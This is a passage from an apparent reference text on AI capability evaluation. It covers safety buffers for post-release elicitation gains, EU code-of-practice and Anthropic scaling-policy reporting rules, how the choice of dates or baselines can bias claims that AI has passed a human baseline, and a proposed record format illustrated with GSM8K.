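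Davidson and colleagues cite a rule that Anthropic adopted in 2023 as an example of a buffer. The company counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and it considered the threshold reached if the model passed at least half the tasks. A model with an average success rate of 5% could therefore trigger the rule. The developer then has to act on the date the model crosses a deliberately low threshold, which may come well before anyone sees it do the dangerous task reliably.

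Nobody knows how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", but the company later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that margin, because its techniques could not predict it confidently. If the factor of six refers to training computation, as it appears to, a single method with a compute-equivalent gain of 20 would exceed it. But Davidson and colleagues caution that researchers may choose tests that make their methods look good, so typical gains could be smaller than published ones.

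The right buffer size also depends on how the model is released. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use the model and can block dangerous uses, which is possible when customers reach the model through the developer's servers. A developer can't take back published weights, so its buffer should allow for every method that people might discover over many years.

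### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for *general-purpose AI* covers models that people can use for many different tasks. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, finalized in July 2025, is for developers of the most advanced models. The people who chaired the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

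Companies that sign the code agree to several things that bear on later elicitation:

- They test with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, adapting prompts, tools, scaffolds and computation. They must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model.
- They leave a safety margin that takes account of "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and of tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do.
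- They monitor the model for as long as it is on the market, and give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it.
- They tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how its scores compare with human baselines.

The company has to send the AI Office its first report around the time of release, and must revise it later if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples of possible reasons include new tools, more computation per answer, and better ways of testing. A new prompt that greatly raised a released model's scores would arguably count as a better way of testing, although the code does not list prompts. For its most capable models, the company also has to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities have not changed.

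That exception is hard to apply when someone finds a better prompt for a released model. A company could claim that the model's abilities haven't changed because its weights haven't. But under the code, extra tools and computation count as changes in what a model can do, even though they don't alter the weights. By the same reasoning, the new prompt would also count as a change.

Anthropic used to have an explicit rule for deciding when a new or existing model needed a full assessment. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in May 2025, one trigger was a large improvement on automated tests. Another was the accumulation of six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation methods, for which the policy linked to the paper by Davidson and colleagues. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no good way to measure how much the new methods had added.

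In the assessment, Anthropic also had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" methods, meaning those a moderately resourced group could use. It made informal forecasts of how much such methods would raise the scores before the next round of tests.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) no longer contains the six-month trigger. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models. The July 2026 rules for these reports also contain no trigger based on elicitation, and the extra analyses they require between reports depend on there being a new or newly assessed model. If someone discovered a powerful new prompt for an old model the day after a report came out, Anthropic could wait up to six months before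 discussing it. It might act sooner, and frequent reports on every public model give it regular chances to notice, but an outsider can't easily check whether it reran the tests. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, welcomes the reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

The EU code does more to help outsiders test released models, but only while those models are on the market. Companies must keep certain documents, including descriptions of a model's architecture and its test results, for at least ten years after its release. These documents don't include the weights, so a developer can follow the code and still leave historians unable to test an old model with a new method.

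### Choosing the date that gives the right answer

If the right date depends on the question, authors can choose the question that gives them the result they want. On GSM8K, the interval between scores of 25% and 60% is zero by release date but could be almost two years by training date. An author who wants to show that AI crosses such ranges quickly can use release dates and claim to be interested in what the public could use, while one who wants to show steady progress can use training dates and claim to be interested in model development. Both reasons are legitimate, so readers can't tell whether an author chose the date for the stated reason or for the result it gives.

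Authors can reduce this problem by stating their question and choice of date before they collect data. This constrains them for future crossings, but only weakly for past ones, because most people who study GSM8K already know roughly when GPT-4 came out.

An author who chooses one date would do better to report the result under the other two as well. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the choice and, if it does, judge the author's reason for it. If the training date is too uncertain to give a useful result, the author should report the whole range.

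An author can choose more than the date. ARC-AGI-2 has at least three human baselines (53%, 60% and 75%) and two sets of puzzles. Combined with three kinds of date, these give at least 18 versions of the crossing, before anyone sets a limit on computation. An author who reports all three dates can still pick the most convenient baseline. Davidson and colleagues recommend that future studies of elicitation methods name their tests in advance, and the same advice applies to the human baseline, the permitted methods and the limit on computation.

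### A record for a claimed crossing

The table shows a short record that could accompany any claim that AI has passed a human baseline. The record is this reference's proposal, not an existing standard. The right-hand column gives an example for the children's score on GSM8K.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline group | Children aged 9 to 12; "small sample", number unpublished |
| Threshold | Above 60% |
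| Test version | GSM8K test problems; the children took a test drawn from the same dataset |
| Model | PaLM, 540 billion parameters, for the first known score; code-davinci-002 for the release date |
| Method | Eight worked examples in the prompt, then self-consistency |
| Inference budget | 40 attempts per problem |
| Training date | Probably July 2021 to 15 March 2022 |
| Release date | 15 March 2022 |
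| Elicitation date | October 2021 to 6 April 2022; the later date is that of the published score |
| Retro-tests tried | LaMDA 27.7% and code-davinci-001 23.4%, both with self-consistency; none known for the original GPT-3 |

The *inference budget* is the amount of computation allowed for each answer. The record should give at least the number of attempts, and preferably the tokens or cost when the developer reports them. It should also name the model behind each date, because different dates for the same crossing can come from different models.

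A range is more useful than a single date that looks exact. Anyone who later finds a log from OpenAI can narrow the range in the example.

The record should include failed retro-tests, and each entry should give the weights, the method and the score. The two failures in the example are the main evidence that older weights could not have passed, though that evidence is incomplete because GPT-3 was not tested. If a later retro-test changes the training date, the analyst should add the new date and the day of the change but keep the old date, since other people may already have used it to calculate a traversal time.
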